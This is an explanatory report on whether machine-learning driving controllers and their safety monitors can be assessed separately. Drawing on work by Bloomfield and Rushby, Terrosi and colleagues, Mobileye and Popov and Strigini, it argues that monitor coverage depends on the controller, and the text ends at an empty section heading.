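# Assessing machine-learning components and their safety monitors together or separately

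## Why machine-learning components are given safety monitors

A safety monitor is a part of a machine that watches another part, or the surroundings, and triggers a safe action when it detects danger. In a nuclear power station, for example, a shutdown system separate from the equipment that runs the plant stops the reactor when a reading crosses a safety limit. Engineers now also put monitors beside machine-learning (ML) components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a hand-written program. An ML component often does the machine's main task, such as driving a car. Some papers call the monitor a checker or a guard, and older ones call the ML component the primary, the controller or the operational channel.

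Engineers pair machine-learning components with safety monitors because they cannot verify the components to the standard that a life-critical machine needs, but may be able to verify a small, simple monitor to that standard.

### What makes a learned component hard to verify

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) describes how conventional critical software is checked. Engineers first list the hazards, meaning the circumstances likely to lead to harm. They write requirements to remove or reduce those hazards, turn the requirements into a specification, and write code to match it. Reviewers then compare the specification with the requirements and the code with the specification, and look for anything extra in the code that could do damage. At each step, somebody must be able to explain why a safety property holds.

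A neural network has no such links. Training adjusts its millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs on the training examples are good enough. Nobody decides beforehand what a given weight should do or can work out its purpose afterwards. Developers hope that a network which handles its training examples will also handle similar ones, but they have no strong method to guarantee it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) write in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that the network lacks an explicit design derived from a specification, so verifiers have nothing to verify it against.

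Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, add two difficulties with perception, the task of working out from sensor signals what is in the surroundings. Camera images can vary in so many ways that no test programme covers all the conditions a car will meet. Networks also give wrong answers with high confidence, so a network's own confidence score is an unreliable warning of errors. In one of their examples, a network that labels street scenes was trained on data with no category for dogs, so it cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road.

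Retraining makes a machine-learning component harder to review. Under established practice, engineers should change a safety-critical system as little as possible and document each change, so that reviewers can concentrate on what is different. Makers of self-driving cars instead keep collecting data from their fleets and retraining, as Terrosi and colleagues point out. A reviewer who compares the old weights with the new ones will see many small changes, but cannot tell from them whether the car now brakes a little later for cyclists.

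Test driving alone cannot fill the gap. Bloomfield and Rushby use a result from reliability statistics that if a system has run for some number of hours without failure, and nothing else is known about it, the odds of it running that long again without failure are about even. American roads see a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A car ten times safer would have about one per billion miles, and driving that far at 30 miles an hour takes some 33 million hours. In the chip maker NVIDIA's *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues put the rate to be demonstrated in a similar range, at one failure in 10 million to 100 million hours, more than any fleet could drive before production. A thousand cars running day and night would need almost four years to log 33 million hours, and by then the maker would have retrained the controller many times.

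### A learned controller and a braking monitor

Terrosi and colleagues simulated a small system that shows how a monitor helps, and this report uses it as an example throughout. The controller is a neural network that drives a car by turning camera images directly into steering and pedal commands, an arrangement called end-to-end learning. The monitor has its own sensor, a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. If the car gets closer to an obstacle ahead than the minimum safe distance and the controller does not brake, the monitor applies the emergency brake. The monitor has no access to the controller's inner workings and can respond only to what the controller does.

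Suppose the car is approaching a parked van. There are four ways the next few seconds can go:

- The controller slows down or steers round the van in good time, and the monitor stays silent. This is the safe outcome, and in any car fit for the road it is by far the most common.
- The controller carries on towards the van, and the monitor brakes soon enough to stop short of it: an accident prevented.
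- The controller was about to pass the van with room to spare, but the monitor brakes anyway. Engineers call this a false alarm.
- The controller carries on, and the monitor either fails to detect the van or detects it and brakes too late. The result is an accident.

Counting these outcomes gives three measures. The hazard rate is how often the ML component would cause an accident without the monitor. Coverage is the fraction of those accidents that the monitor prevents. The accident rate is how often the system has an accident with the monitor active. Suppose that over a million kilometres the controller alone would have crashed 20 times, and the monitor prevented 18 of those crashes. The hazard rate is then 20 per million kilometres, the coverage is 18/20, or 90%, and the accident rate is 2 per million kilometres.

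The first two figures are harder to obtain than the third because they depend on what would have happened if the monitor had not triggered. Engineers cannot observe this on a real road and have to judge it, but in a simulator they can run the same trip with the monitor off and then on.

Coverage does not count false alarms, so a monitor that braked at every shadow could score very well on it. Passengers would not put up with such a car for long, and it might not be safe either, because a car that brakes hard for no visible reason may be hit from behind. Terrosi and colleagues note that rear-end collisions of this kind are frequent in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. A real car's accident rate has to include the accidents its monitor causes, which the invented figures leave out.

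Engineers may state a hazard rate per hour, per kilometre or per demand. A demand is one situation that the system has to handle in operation, such as a van at the kerb, a left turn across traffic or a child near a crossing. Which demands occur, and how often, depends on the operational design domain, the stated conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which the system is meant to work. City streets are harder for a self-driving car than motorways and traffic jams, so a hazard rate for motorways does not apply there. The car must also recognise when it is leaving its domain.

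This evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The case has a single top-level claim, for instance that the car will have fewer than a given number of accidents per million kilometres within its domain. Smaller claims support it, and each of those rests on measurements, analyses or tests. For a system with a monitor, Bloomfield and Rushby want one part of the case to cover the monitor, another to cover the main system, and an argument to join the two. A flaw in the joining argument can undermine the conclusion even when both parts are sound.

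### Trusting the guard or trusting the component

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on how much of the safety case should rest on the ML component itself. Under the dependability perspective, engineers trust the component as little as possible. They assume it will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler systems, at least some of them conventionally engineered, that stop a failure from causing an accident. Under the trustworthiness perspective, engineers seek assurance of the component itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal restrictions and automated examination. For the example car, an engineer who takes the dependability perspective would ask how good the braking monitor is, while one who takes the trustworthiness perspective would ask how the network was trained and tested, and might treat the monitor as a useful extra.

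Bloomfield and Rushby belong firmly to the first school. They object that work in the second often fails to assess realistically what harm could occur and how much confidence is needed that it will be prevented. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue more bluntly that developers should stop pursuing "safe AI" and aim for the safe use of AI, treating learned parts as untrusted black boxes. In their longer report, they still accept that both outlooks have merit when carried out well, and they place real systems on a spectrum between the two, according to how much the safety case relies on the quality of the ML component.

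A safety monitor needs information about its surroundings, and in many settings only machine learning can provide it. An ordinary navigation system is enough for a monitor that keeps an unmanned aircraft inside a fixed block of airspace, because the monitor needs only the aircraft's position. A monitor for a car in traffic, however, needs to detect pedestrians, cyclists, lane markings and signals. If it relies on the controller's perception, it will miss any pedestrian the controller misses. If it uses a second neural network, engineers again have to verify a neural network, which is the problem the monitor was supposed to solve.

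The lidar monitor avoids both problems by using very little information, but this also limits it. Ferreira and colleagues explain that a simple laser signal does not distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow down slightly. A monitor that stopped for everything would make the car close to useless. Obstacles straight ahead are also only one of many dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents with human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which the emergency brakes of ordinary cars helped prevent some rear-end collisions but no sideways collisions at junctions.

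The monitor's crudeness also affects the controller. A controller may correctly calculate that a manoeuvre is safe and still have to avoid it because it would trigger the emergency brake. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers must design the layers of such a system as a whole. Their conclusion is about design, but it also counts against treating the controller and monitor as unconnected.

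Their own proposal uses several layers. A guard with learned perception handles most problems early and gently, and a conventional emergency brake handles the rest. The safety assurance rests on the conventional brake, while the learned guard makes harsh braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate. They leave open whether a conventional brake can catch enough of the remaining cases in city traffic.

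Industry already uses safety monitors that contain machine learning. The robotaxi company Zoox (2026) describes an extra layer of collision checking that uses its own perception and algorithms to check the main system's planned path and can intervene. Zoox's job advertisement *Software Engineer* (2026) adds that the perception in its collision avoidance system combines interpretable geometric algorithms with deep learning. Building such a monitor differently from the main system is useful, but the monitor is no longer the small conventional device that engineers could hope to verify completely.

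### A pairing on the road

The robotaxi operator Waymo describes a similar arrangement in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A generative ML model on board the car proposes trajectories, or paths for the next stretch of driving, and a separate validation layer verifies them. The fleet had by then driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, defended this general approach in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), arguing that better AI is not enough and that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. He was speaking of competitors, so he had a commercial interest in this judgement. But NVIDIA, which sells driving software built around an end-to-end model, concedes part of the point. Marco Pavone, its lead researcher on autonomous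 vehicles, said in an NVIDIA announcement that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", which means checking a system piece by piece.

Waymo's separate validation layer seems to take at least some of its information from the learned side of the system. The large learned model behind the driving software produces both trajectories and signals for validating them, and Waymo counts it as an advantage that the model's explicit lists of objects and road features allow safety checks while the car is driving. Waymo's account gives no coverage figure for the layer and is too brief to show how much the layer could catch if the learned model misread the scene.

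The driving model also changes often. In what Waymo calls its flywheel, software flags poor driving in the fleet's records, engineers generate better alternatives as training data, and the model learns from them. Waymo releases the new version once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk, so the validation layer checks a different controller after each release.

A company in this position could avoid much testing if it could measure the monitor's coverage once, measure the hazard rate of each new controller, and combine the two figures. Otherwise it has to measure the whole car's accident rate again after every round of training. Can engineers assess the two parts separately, or does changing one affect the assessment of the other?

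## The argument for assessing the two parts separately

The case for assessing the ML component and its monitor separately has three premises:

1. Engineers can measure the hazard rate, h, on the ML component alone.
2. Coverage, c, is a fixed property of the monitor.
3. Retraining the ML component changes h and leaves c as it was.

Therefore the accident rate of the complete system is h(1 − c), and after an update engineers need only a new estimate of h.

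The example car had a hazard rate of 20 per million kilometres and coverage of 90%, so its accident rate was 2 per million kilometres. Suppose the maker retrains the controller, tests it without the monitor, and finds that it would now crash 10 times per million kilometres. By this argument, the car's accident rate has fallen to 1 per million kilometres, and the maker has not had to test the monitor again.

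If h and c both describe the same controller on the same roads, h(1 − c) equals the accident rate by definition, leaving aside any accidents that the monitor causes by braking needlessly. Engineers need the premises because they want to take h from one set of tests and c from another. Premise 2 lets them measure coverage on hazards from any convenient source, and Premise 3 lets them keep using the result for controllers developed later.

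Premise 3 follows from premise 2, since a fixed property of the monitor cannot change with the controller. But a maker could also defend premise 3 without premise 2. The maker might admit that coverage differs between a cautious controller and a reckless one, and still expect an ordinary round of retraining to leave coverage about the same, or at least not to lower it.

### What separate assessment saves

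Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−rT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than r, a tester needs enough accident-free hours that a car with rate r would have only a 5% chance of getting through them. Setting e^(−rT) to 0.05 gives rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the tester needs about 3/r accident-free hours.

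Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, cite the well-known figure that a driverless car must drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it has fewer fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. They add that any change to the code invalidates the evidence.

Tests much shorter than 1/p hours prove little about a car with a small accident probability p per hour. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) prove in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that such a car has at least a 13% chance of driving 1/p hours without an accident, so even a test of that length cannot reliably distinguish it from a car that never crashes.

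For a target of one accident in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), testing the whole car takes 30 million hours. Separate assessment splits the target into a hazard rate of at most 10⁻⁴ per hour and a monitor miss rate of at most one hazard in a thousand. The same rule gives the amount of testing needed for each, counted in hours for the hazard rate and in hazards for the monitor.

| Claim to show with 95% confidence | Evidence needed if nothing goes wrong | Repeat after retraining? |
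|---|---|---|
| Accident rate of the whole car is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours without an accident | Yes |
| Hazard rate of the ML component is at most 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 hours without a hazard | Yes |
| Monitor misses at most 1 hazard in 1,000 | About 3,000 hazards and no misses | No |

A fleet of a thousand cars that needed years for the first test would finish the second in 30 hours.

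The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of separate assessment. Each of the two smaller claims has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both hold is only about 90%. Testers who want 95% confidence in the combined claim can demand 97.5% for each part, which raises the requirement to about 37,000 hours and 3,700 hazards. A single hazard during the test of the ML component would also lengthen that test, to about 47,000 hours at the original confidence. These corrections are small compared with a several-hundredfold reduction in testing.

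The source of the 3,000 hazards matters much more. A controller that meets its target produces at most one hazard every 10,000 hours, so waiting for it to produce 3,000 would take at least 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole car. To save time, testers have to get the hazards from a simulator, from staged situations on a test track, or from an older and worse controller. Terrosi and colleagues, who set out the argument to dispute it, say its supporters measure coverage through extensive simulation. Premise 2 justifies using these sources because, if coverage is fixed, a staged hazard tests the monitor as well as one that the current controller would have produced.

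### Doers, checkers and guards

Engineers had reasons to separate complex parts from simple ones long before the formula h × (1 − c) was used. Philip Koopman, an American specialist in self-driving car safety, promotes a design called doer/checker. The doer performs the main task, and the checker examines its output and forces a safe action if the output is dangerous. Developers can then put most of their verification effort into the checker and improve the doer through a less formal process. Concentrating verification on the checker resembles the splitting of integrity levels in road-vehicle standards.

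*SafeDSE* (2026) lists what several variants of the design protect against. If the doer and checker share a processor, the only protection listed is that the checker detects implausible outputs. If the checker runs on a separate processor, a random hardware fault in the doer's processor does not prevent detection. If the checker is also written differently from the doer, it does not reproduce the doer's systematic faults. In another variant, two checkers monitor each other as well as the doer.

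These are yes-or-no statements about how the design works. A safety case needs them, but they do not give the fraction of the doer's dangerous outputs that the checker will classify as implausible. An engineer who wants to measure that fraction without the doer relies on premise 2. Keeping the same figure after replacing the doer also relies on premise 3.

The same division appears under other names. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes Synergistic Redundancy, a design that decouples a "mission layer" from a safety layer. It also describes a proposal by Costello and Xu for certifying autonomous naval aircraft, in which a monitor switches an aircraft to deterministic guidance when the aircraft is about to leave its permitted envelope.

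Safety cases can follow this division too. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British consultancy Adelard, wrote a set of safety-case templates for the defence laboratory Dstl. Their main example is a machine-learning sensor, such as a camera with object-recognition software, surrounded by guards. The template has one claim about the sensor, a second that the guards detect any departure from the permitted range of operation, and a third that the recovery action returns the system to that range. Teams can collect evidence for each claim separately. In this example the guards contain no machine learning, so engineers can verify them by established methods.

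A guard of this kind may even seem unaffected when the model is retrained. One example in the templates makes small changes to the most influential features of the sensor's input and checks whether the output stays the same. If the output often changes, the guard treats it as doubtful. The method treats the network as a black box, so developers can apply it to a model that they update regularly, but Bloomfield and colleagues caution that developers may still need evidence that the method's confidence values are valid.

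Bloomfield and colleagues combine the parts through an argument, labelled a "side claim" in their template, rather than simply multiplying the results. They locate the difficult reasoning in that claim. The doubts they say a safety case must address include a lack of diversity between sensor and guard, and a monitor that goes out of date as the sensor learns. They also expect a change to an ML component to prompt an assessment of its effect on the wider system, which may show that the guards need additional protections. The templates therefore allow separate evidence without assuming premises 2 and 3, but a team that does not examine the side claim assumes both by default.

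### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive, but they argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot be all three at once. A verifiable monitor is small enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing, a tolerant one intervenes only when necessary, and a sensitive one prevents accidents across a wide range of ordinary conditions. In falling snow, for instance, a lidar receives reflections from the snowflakes. A monitor that mistakes them for obstacles will stop the car on an empty road, while one with a crude filter may filter out a motorcycle too. A filter good enough to distinguish snowflakes from a motorcycle is likely to be too complex to verify.

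Certified control is a proposed design in which the main controller must submit a certificate for each action before taking it. The certificate contains the action, a selection of sensor readings that support it and, if needed, a statement of how to interpret them. The monitor checks the certificate rather than interpreting the scene itself. If the check fails, the monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

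To drive straight ahead, for example, the controller might submit a set of lidar points and a distance. Each point is physical evidence that nothing blocked the laser pulse between the sensor and the place where it was reflected. If the points cover the whole cross-section of the path densely enough, no obstacle above a certain size can stand within that distance. Picking out suitable points in a snowstorm may take sophisticated software, perhaps including a neural network, but checking them takes very little software. The sensor unit signs its readings electronically, so the controller can select readings but cannot fabricate them.

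Jackson and colleagues use seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, to illustrate how much verification effort a small monitor saves. Formally verifying the kernel took some 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years. Nobody could put that much effort per line into all the software of a self-driving car, and the researchers doubt that its neural networks can be verified at all. In certified control, the proof has to cover only the monitor, although the safety case must still justify trust in the sensors and actuators.

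This design is meant to make premises 2 and 3 true by construction. If a valid certificate establishes that an action is safe, it makes no difference which controller assembled it, and engineers can retrain the controller without repeating the proof. They would not need h to bound the accident rate, though a bad controller would make the car stop constantly. The safety case then depends on the argument, made at design time, that passing the check is enough for safety. Jackson and colleagues implemented the design on a race car and formally verified a certificate for lidar-based obstacle detection. They also designed certificates for lane following but had not yet verified them, so the proof covered only a small part of driving.

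### Mobileye's redundant sensing

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, make a numerical argument for separate validation. They set a target of 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. Demonstrating that rate directly would take on the order of a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles. If the maker then changed one line of the planning software, testing would have to start again, because the change might have introduced a new failure.

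For planning, they propose formal rules of safe driving, intended to guarantee that the car never causes an accident as long as it perceives the road correctly. For sensing, they propose three subsystems that use different technologies. Each subsystem decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority.

Let p be the highest probability with which any one subsystem misses a danger. The majority misses a danger only if at least two of the three subsystems miss it. If their errors were independent, a given pair would both miss it with probability at most p². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume only that this probability is at most k times the product of the two separate probabilities, for some constant k. There are three pairs, so the combined system misses a danger with probability at most 3kp². Adding the same bound for "ghosts", or dangers that are not there, gives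 6kp².

With k = 1, a target of 10⁻⁹ requires p to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Testers can therefore validate each subsystem on something like 10⁵ hours of data instead of 10⁹. The approach still works with a fair amount of dependence between subsystems, because the data needed grows only with the square root of k. If pairs of subsystems failed together a hundred times as often as independence predicts, each subsystem would need ten times as much data, or roughly 10⁶ hours, which is still far less than 10⁹.

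But engineers do need a bound on k. Testers could measure k directly only by observing how often subsystems fail together, and those joint failures are about as rare as the accidents in question. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue from physics that k should be small. Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make a camera miss objects and a lidar report objects that aren't there. These reasons are plausible, but they don't give a value for k.

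The argument closely fits the controller and monitor if one subsystem monitors another. The monitor's uncovered fraction, 1 − c, is the probability that it misses a danger that the other subsystem has already missed. Under full independence, this equals the monitor's ordinary miss rate, whichever subsystem it is paired with, as premise 2 requires. The constant k allows for some error in premise 2. To validate an update to one subsystem alone, engineers also need the bound on k to still hold after the update, which is a form of premise 3.

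When judging how well the sensing serves ordinary, comfortable driving, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly assume that any reasonable driving policy has only a minor effect on what the sensors encounter, and that simple adjustments to the data can correct for it. They therefore record the test data from human drivers instead of from their own car, which lets them test every major update of the sensing system offline.

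Mobileye has kept the core of the argument. It now describes two sensing subsystems, one using only cameras and the other radar and lidar, and builds development cars that can drive on either alone. Mobileye's account of its safety methodology states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities, so the company can validate each against a much less strict target. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* says this requires tens of thousands of hours, compared with hundreds of millions for every software update if a car merges its sensor data before building a picture of the road. In Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), chief executive Amnon Shashua compares the arrangement to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at the same moment.

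*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, describes a design closer still to a controller and monitor. It has a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. The primary proposes a path, and the guardian checks whether it is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car follows the fallback's path. Suppose each system fails with probability at most ε. A bad path from the primary gets through only if the guardian also fails, and a bad path from the fallback matters only if the primary or the guardian has failed too. An accident therefore takes at least two failures, and its probability is of order ε². The presentation states this result for fully independent failures and omits the constant k, which allowed for some dependence in 2017.

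This calculation is only part of Mobileye's safety case. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, call a long average time between failures critical but insufficient, and also require that the system eliminate unreasonable risk. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, the company uses redundancy against rare errors that are hard to predict or reproduce, and has a separate process for unreasonable risks such as a baby lying on the road. Applying the calculation only to the rare errors is easier to defend, because it treats failures as chance events, an assumption that poorly fits failures that recur in recognisable circumstances.

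Assessing the two parts separately is commercially attractive because a company that had to test for a hundred million hours of driving before every update could hardly update at all. CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026) reports that Mobileye plans to start with about 100 robotaxis in 2027 and grow to roughly 17,000 over five years. Even the larger fleet, driving day and night, would take about eight months to cover that many hours.

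### The premises in dispute

Premise 1 has practical difficulties. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator may predict one driving policy's accident rate correctly and still be wrong about the next. The new policy might, once in a hundred million times, make an odd move that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator does not model. But the same problem would spoil a simulated test of the whole car, so it is no reason to prefer joint assessment. In principle, h is a property of the ML component in its surroundings, and engineers can estimate it by testing for long enough in representative conditions.

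Joint assessment does not need premises 2 and 3, because testers measure the accident rate of the actual pair. The entire saving from separate assessment comes from these premises. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) also want to carry statistical guarantees from components up to the whole system. They treat whether and how this can work as a research question, and they analyse the whole system as well as the ML component, because studying the component alone may miss risks that arise from its interactions.

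Terrosi and colleagues go further and call the saving "illusory" because coverage depends on the controller. They would welcome a strong argument that improving the controller cannot make the vehicle less safe, since it would support a simple and sound safety case. But they dispute premise 2, that coverage is a fixed property of the monitor, and premise 3, that retraining leaves coverage unchanged.

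## Why coverage belongs to the pair and not to the monitor

Premise 2 says that an engineer can measure a monitor's coverage once and print it on the monitor's data sheet. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, examined this assumption with a probability model of a program and its checker. They concluded that coverage describes the checker together with one particular program, and they called measuring a checker in isolation "suspect or meaningless". Their examples come from ordinary software, but the model doesn't depend on how engineers built the program, so it applies equally when the program is a neural network.

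### What the monitor has to catch

In the model, each demand x turns up with a certain frequency, Q(x), which stays the same whichever component engineers install.

For each demand x, the component gives an output y. For the example car, x could be a parked van in the lane, and y the steering and pedal commands over the next few seconds. Some outputs are safe for that demand and others are dangerous. The monitor checks whether the pair (x, y) is dangerous, as far as its sensors allow. Its coverage is the share of dangerous pairs it detects, weighted by how often each pair occurs.

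Q(x) fixes how often each demand arrives, but the component determines the output y. The same monitor can therefore detect different proportions of the failures of two components, even if they fail on exactly the same demands. Popov and Strigini illustrate the model with a program that must calculate the sine of x to within 5%. Its checker has no correct answer to compare against, so it raises the alarm if the output is above 1, the maximum value of a sine, or noticeably larger than x, because the sine of a positive angle never exceeds the angle. Suppose two faulty programs both fail at x = 1, where the correct answer is about 0.84. One returns 1.2, which the checker flags. The other returns 0.5, which passes both tests. On that demand, the checker's coverage is 100% for the first program and 0% for the second.

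Whether a monitor prevents a crash in the van example also depends on the controller. One controller might drive straight at the van without braking, and the lidar monitor would stop the car. Another might notice the van late and swerve into the side of a lorry in the next lane. A monitor that checks only the distance to obstacles ahead may react to that too late or not at all.

Verifying the monitor does not remove this dependence. The sine checker can be free of programming errors and still miss 0.5, because its specification does not require it to catch such a value. Popov and Strigini call this kind of checker partial. A complete checker catches every wrong output and raises no false alarms, which is possible for some calculations. For example, if a program's calculation is reversible, the checker can run it backwards and compare the result with the original input. A complete checker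 that works as specified has 100% coverage of any component, and engineers who can prove something similar for a driving monitor have a much stronger case for not reassessing it after the component is retrained. But if a monitor catches only some dangerous outputs, its coverage could in principle be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on which dangerous outputs the component produces, though Popov and Strigini think the two extremes unlikely.

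Some researchers who evaluate monitors for machine learning already define their measures on the pair. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) writes a monitor as m_f, where f is the model it monitors. Its measure of safety gain compares the monitored model with the same model alone, and its measure of residual hazard compares the monitored model with an ideal one. Neither can be computed without specifying the model. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) deals with monitors that check a barrier certificate, a learned function meant to show that a controlled system stays within safe states. Such a monitor depends on both the controller and the certificate, which the researchers retrained together for one of the test systems.

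### A safer controller in a less safe car

An example with invented figures shows how much the dependence can matter. In type-A hazards, the controller drives towards an obstacle straight ahead. Type-B hazards develop from the side. The monitor catches 95% of type A and 20% of type B. Version 1 of the controller causes 90 type-A and 10 type-B hazards per million hours. The monitor misses 4.5 type-A and 8 type-B hazards, so 12.5 accidents remain per million hours.

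The maker then retrains the controller with many more examples of stationary obstacles. Version 2 causes only 10 type-A hazards but 20 type-B hazards. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which retraining removes the same 80 type-A hazards and changes nothing else.

| Controller | Type A | Type B | All hazards | Coverage | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 87.5% | 12.5 |
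| Version 1 without 80 of its type-A hazards | 10 | 10 | 20 | 57.5% | 8.5 |
| Version 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 45% | 16.5 |

*Hazards and accidents per million hours.*

Between version 1 and version 2, hazards fall by 70% but accidents rise by 32%. An engineer who assessed the component and monitor separately would multiply the new hazard rate by the old miss rate of 12.5% and predict 3.75 accidents, less than a quarter of the true number. The monitor still catches 20% of type B hazards and 95% of the other type, but type B's share of hazards has risen from a tenth to two thirds.

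Terrosi and colleagues expect the same mechanism in learned controllers, and they built a driving simulation to see whether it could happen with a real neural network. As training continues, the controller learns to handle situations that used to need the monitor. It causes fewer hazards, but a growing share of the rest may be of kinds the monitor cannot deal with.

### Falling coverage and falling safety

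In the intermediate case, where retraining removes only type-A hazards, coverage drops from 87.5% to 57.5%, yet the car becomes safer, with 8.5 accidents instead of 12.5. Coverage falls because the controller no longer makes the mistakes that the monitor was good at correcting. A drop in coverage therefore does not prove that an update has done harm, and a maker who tried to keep coverage high for its own sake would be rewarding a controller for making mistakes that the monitor can easily correct.

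Version 2 is more dangerous than version 1 because it has ten extra type-B hazards, which are failures on demands that version 1 handled correctly. Removing a type-A hazard prevents only 0.05 accidents, because the monitor would have caught nearly all type-A hazards anyway, while each new type-B hazard adds 0.8 accidents. One new type-B hazard therefore cancels the benefit of removing 16 type-A hazards. Retraining removed 80 type-A hazards, so five new type-B hazards would have been enough to cancel the whole benefit, and version 2 introduced ten.

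Popov and Strigini describe the same thing happening in ordinary software when a programmer fixes a bug whose effects the checker was catching and, in doing so, introduces another that the checker cannot detect. They also identify the only kind of improvement guaranteed in advance to help, where the new version correctly handles some demands that the old one failed on and doesn't fail on any that the old one handled correctly.

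Strictly, the guarantee also requires that where both versions fail, the new version's wrong output is no harder for the monitor to catch. If a revised sine program returned 0.5 at x = 1 instead of 1.2, it would add no new failure there, because both values are wrong, but the monitor would miss an error it used to catch.

A maker who could show that an update met these conditions would not need to know the coverage, because if the old car was safe enough, the new one would be too. The formula h(1 − c) with the old coverage would still give the wrong number, predicting 2.5 accidents instead of 8.5 in the intermediate case. Testers cannot tell from the hazard rate whether the conditions hold, because a fall from 100 hazards to 30 could mean 70 removals and no new failures, or 80 removals and 10 new failures. To find out, they have to compare the two versions demand by demand.

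### Why average coverage gives no bound

Popov and Strigini's central formula shows why an engineer can't defend premise 2 by measuring coverage separately for each kind of demand and taking an average. The average might seem to belong to the monitor because it is weighted by the frequencies of the demands, which come from the roads.

Let θ(x) be the probability that the component fails on demand x, and let C(x) be the probability that the monitor catches the failure if it does. Nobody knows beforehand which demands a network will fail on, so we can treat θ(x) as the share of all networks the same training process might have produced that fail on x. For a single trained network that is deterministic, θ(x) is either 0 or 1, and the algebra is the same.

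A failure on x goes uncaught with probability θ(x)(1 − C(x)). Write E for the average over all demands, with each demand counted according to its frequency Q(x). Then

P(undetected failure) = E[θ(1 − C)] = E[θ] − E[θC].

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so E[θC] = E[θ]E[C] + Cov(θ, C). Substituting this gives

P(undetected failure) = E[θ](1 − E[C]) − Cov(θ, C).

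The first part of the result is h(1 − c), where h is the component's overall failure probability and c is the monitor's average coverage. The covariance corrects this product for how well the monitor's strengths match the component's weaknesses. If the monitor tends to do well on the demands where the component often fails, the covariance is positive and the system is safer than the product alone implies. The covariance is negative if the monitor tends to be weak on those demands.

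Suppose that in a million hours the example car meets 1,000 situations that could lead to a type-A hazard and 1,000 that could lead to a type-B hazard. Because the two kinds are equally common, average coverage for both versions of the controller is 57.5%, halfway between 95% and 20%. Version 1 has 100 hazards, so the simple product predicts 42.5 accidents. The covariance term subtracts 30, which gives the true figure of 12.5. Version 2 has 30 hazards, so the product predicts 12.75 accidents. Its covariance is negative, so the correction adds 3.75, which gives 16.5.

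The product therefore greatly overestimated the accident rate for version 1 and underestimated it for version 2, even though the monitor and the roads were the same. If engineers knew that the covariance was never negative, they could use the product as an upper limit on the accident rate, since an overestimate is acceptable in a safety case. But Popov and Strigini stress that the sign is unknown, so engineers can't rely on the product as either an upper or a lower limit. Even if they established the sign for one version, they would have to do so again after retraining, because it can change, as it did here.

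Average coverage, E[C], also depends on an arbitrary choice. If the component never fails on a demand x, the monitor has no failures to catch there, so C(x) is undefined. An engineer can assign it any value without affecting the accident rate, because the changes in the product and the covariance cancel, but the value chosen affects E[C]. The true coverage of the pair is E[θC]/E[θ], which weights each demand by how often the component fails on it. Popov and Strigini point out that coverage cannot be defined without assuming a component or a distribution of possible components.

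Engineers can use separate measurements in two better ways, but both have drawbacks. The first is to multiply the hazard rate for each type by the monitor's miss rate for that type and add up the results. With the invented figures, this gives exactly the right answer for both versions. But it requires a separate hazard count for every type, repeated for each new controller, and the coverage within each type must stay constant. This second requirement is premise 2 applied within each type, and the sine checker shows that coverage can differ even within a single demand.

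Engineers can instead use the monitor's lowest coverage of any hazard type, rather than its average. If that is 20%, version 2 can have at most 30 × 0.8 = 24 accidents, which is a valid but loose limit. It holds for any controller whose hazards all belong to types the engineers have examined. But if the monitor misses every hazard of some type, its lowest coverage is zero, and the limit equals the hazard rate, as if the car had no monitor.

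### Independently written programs that fail together

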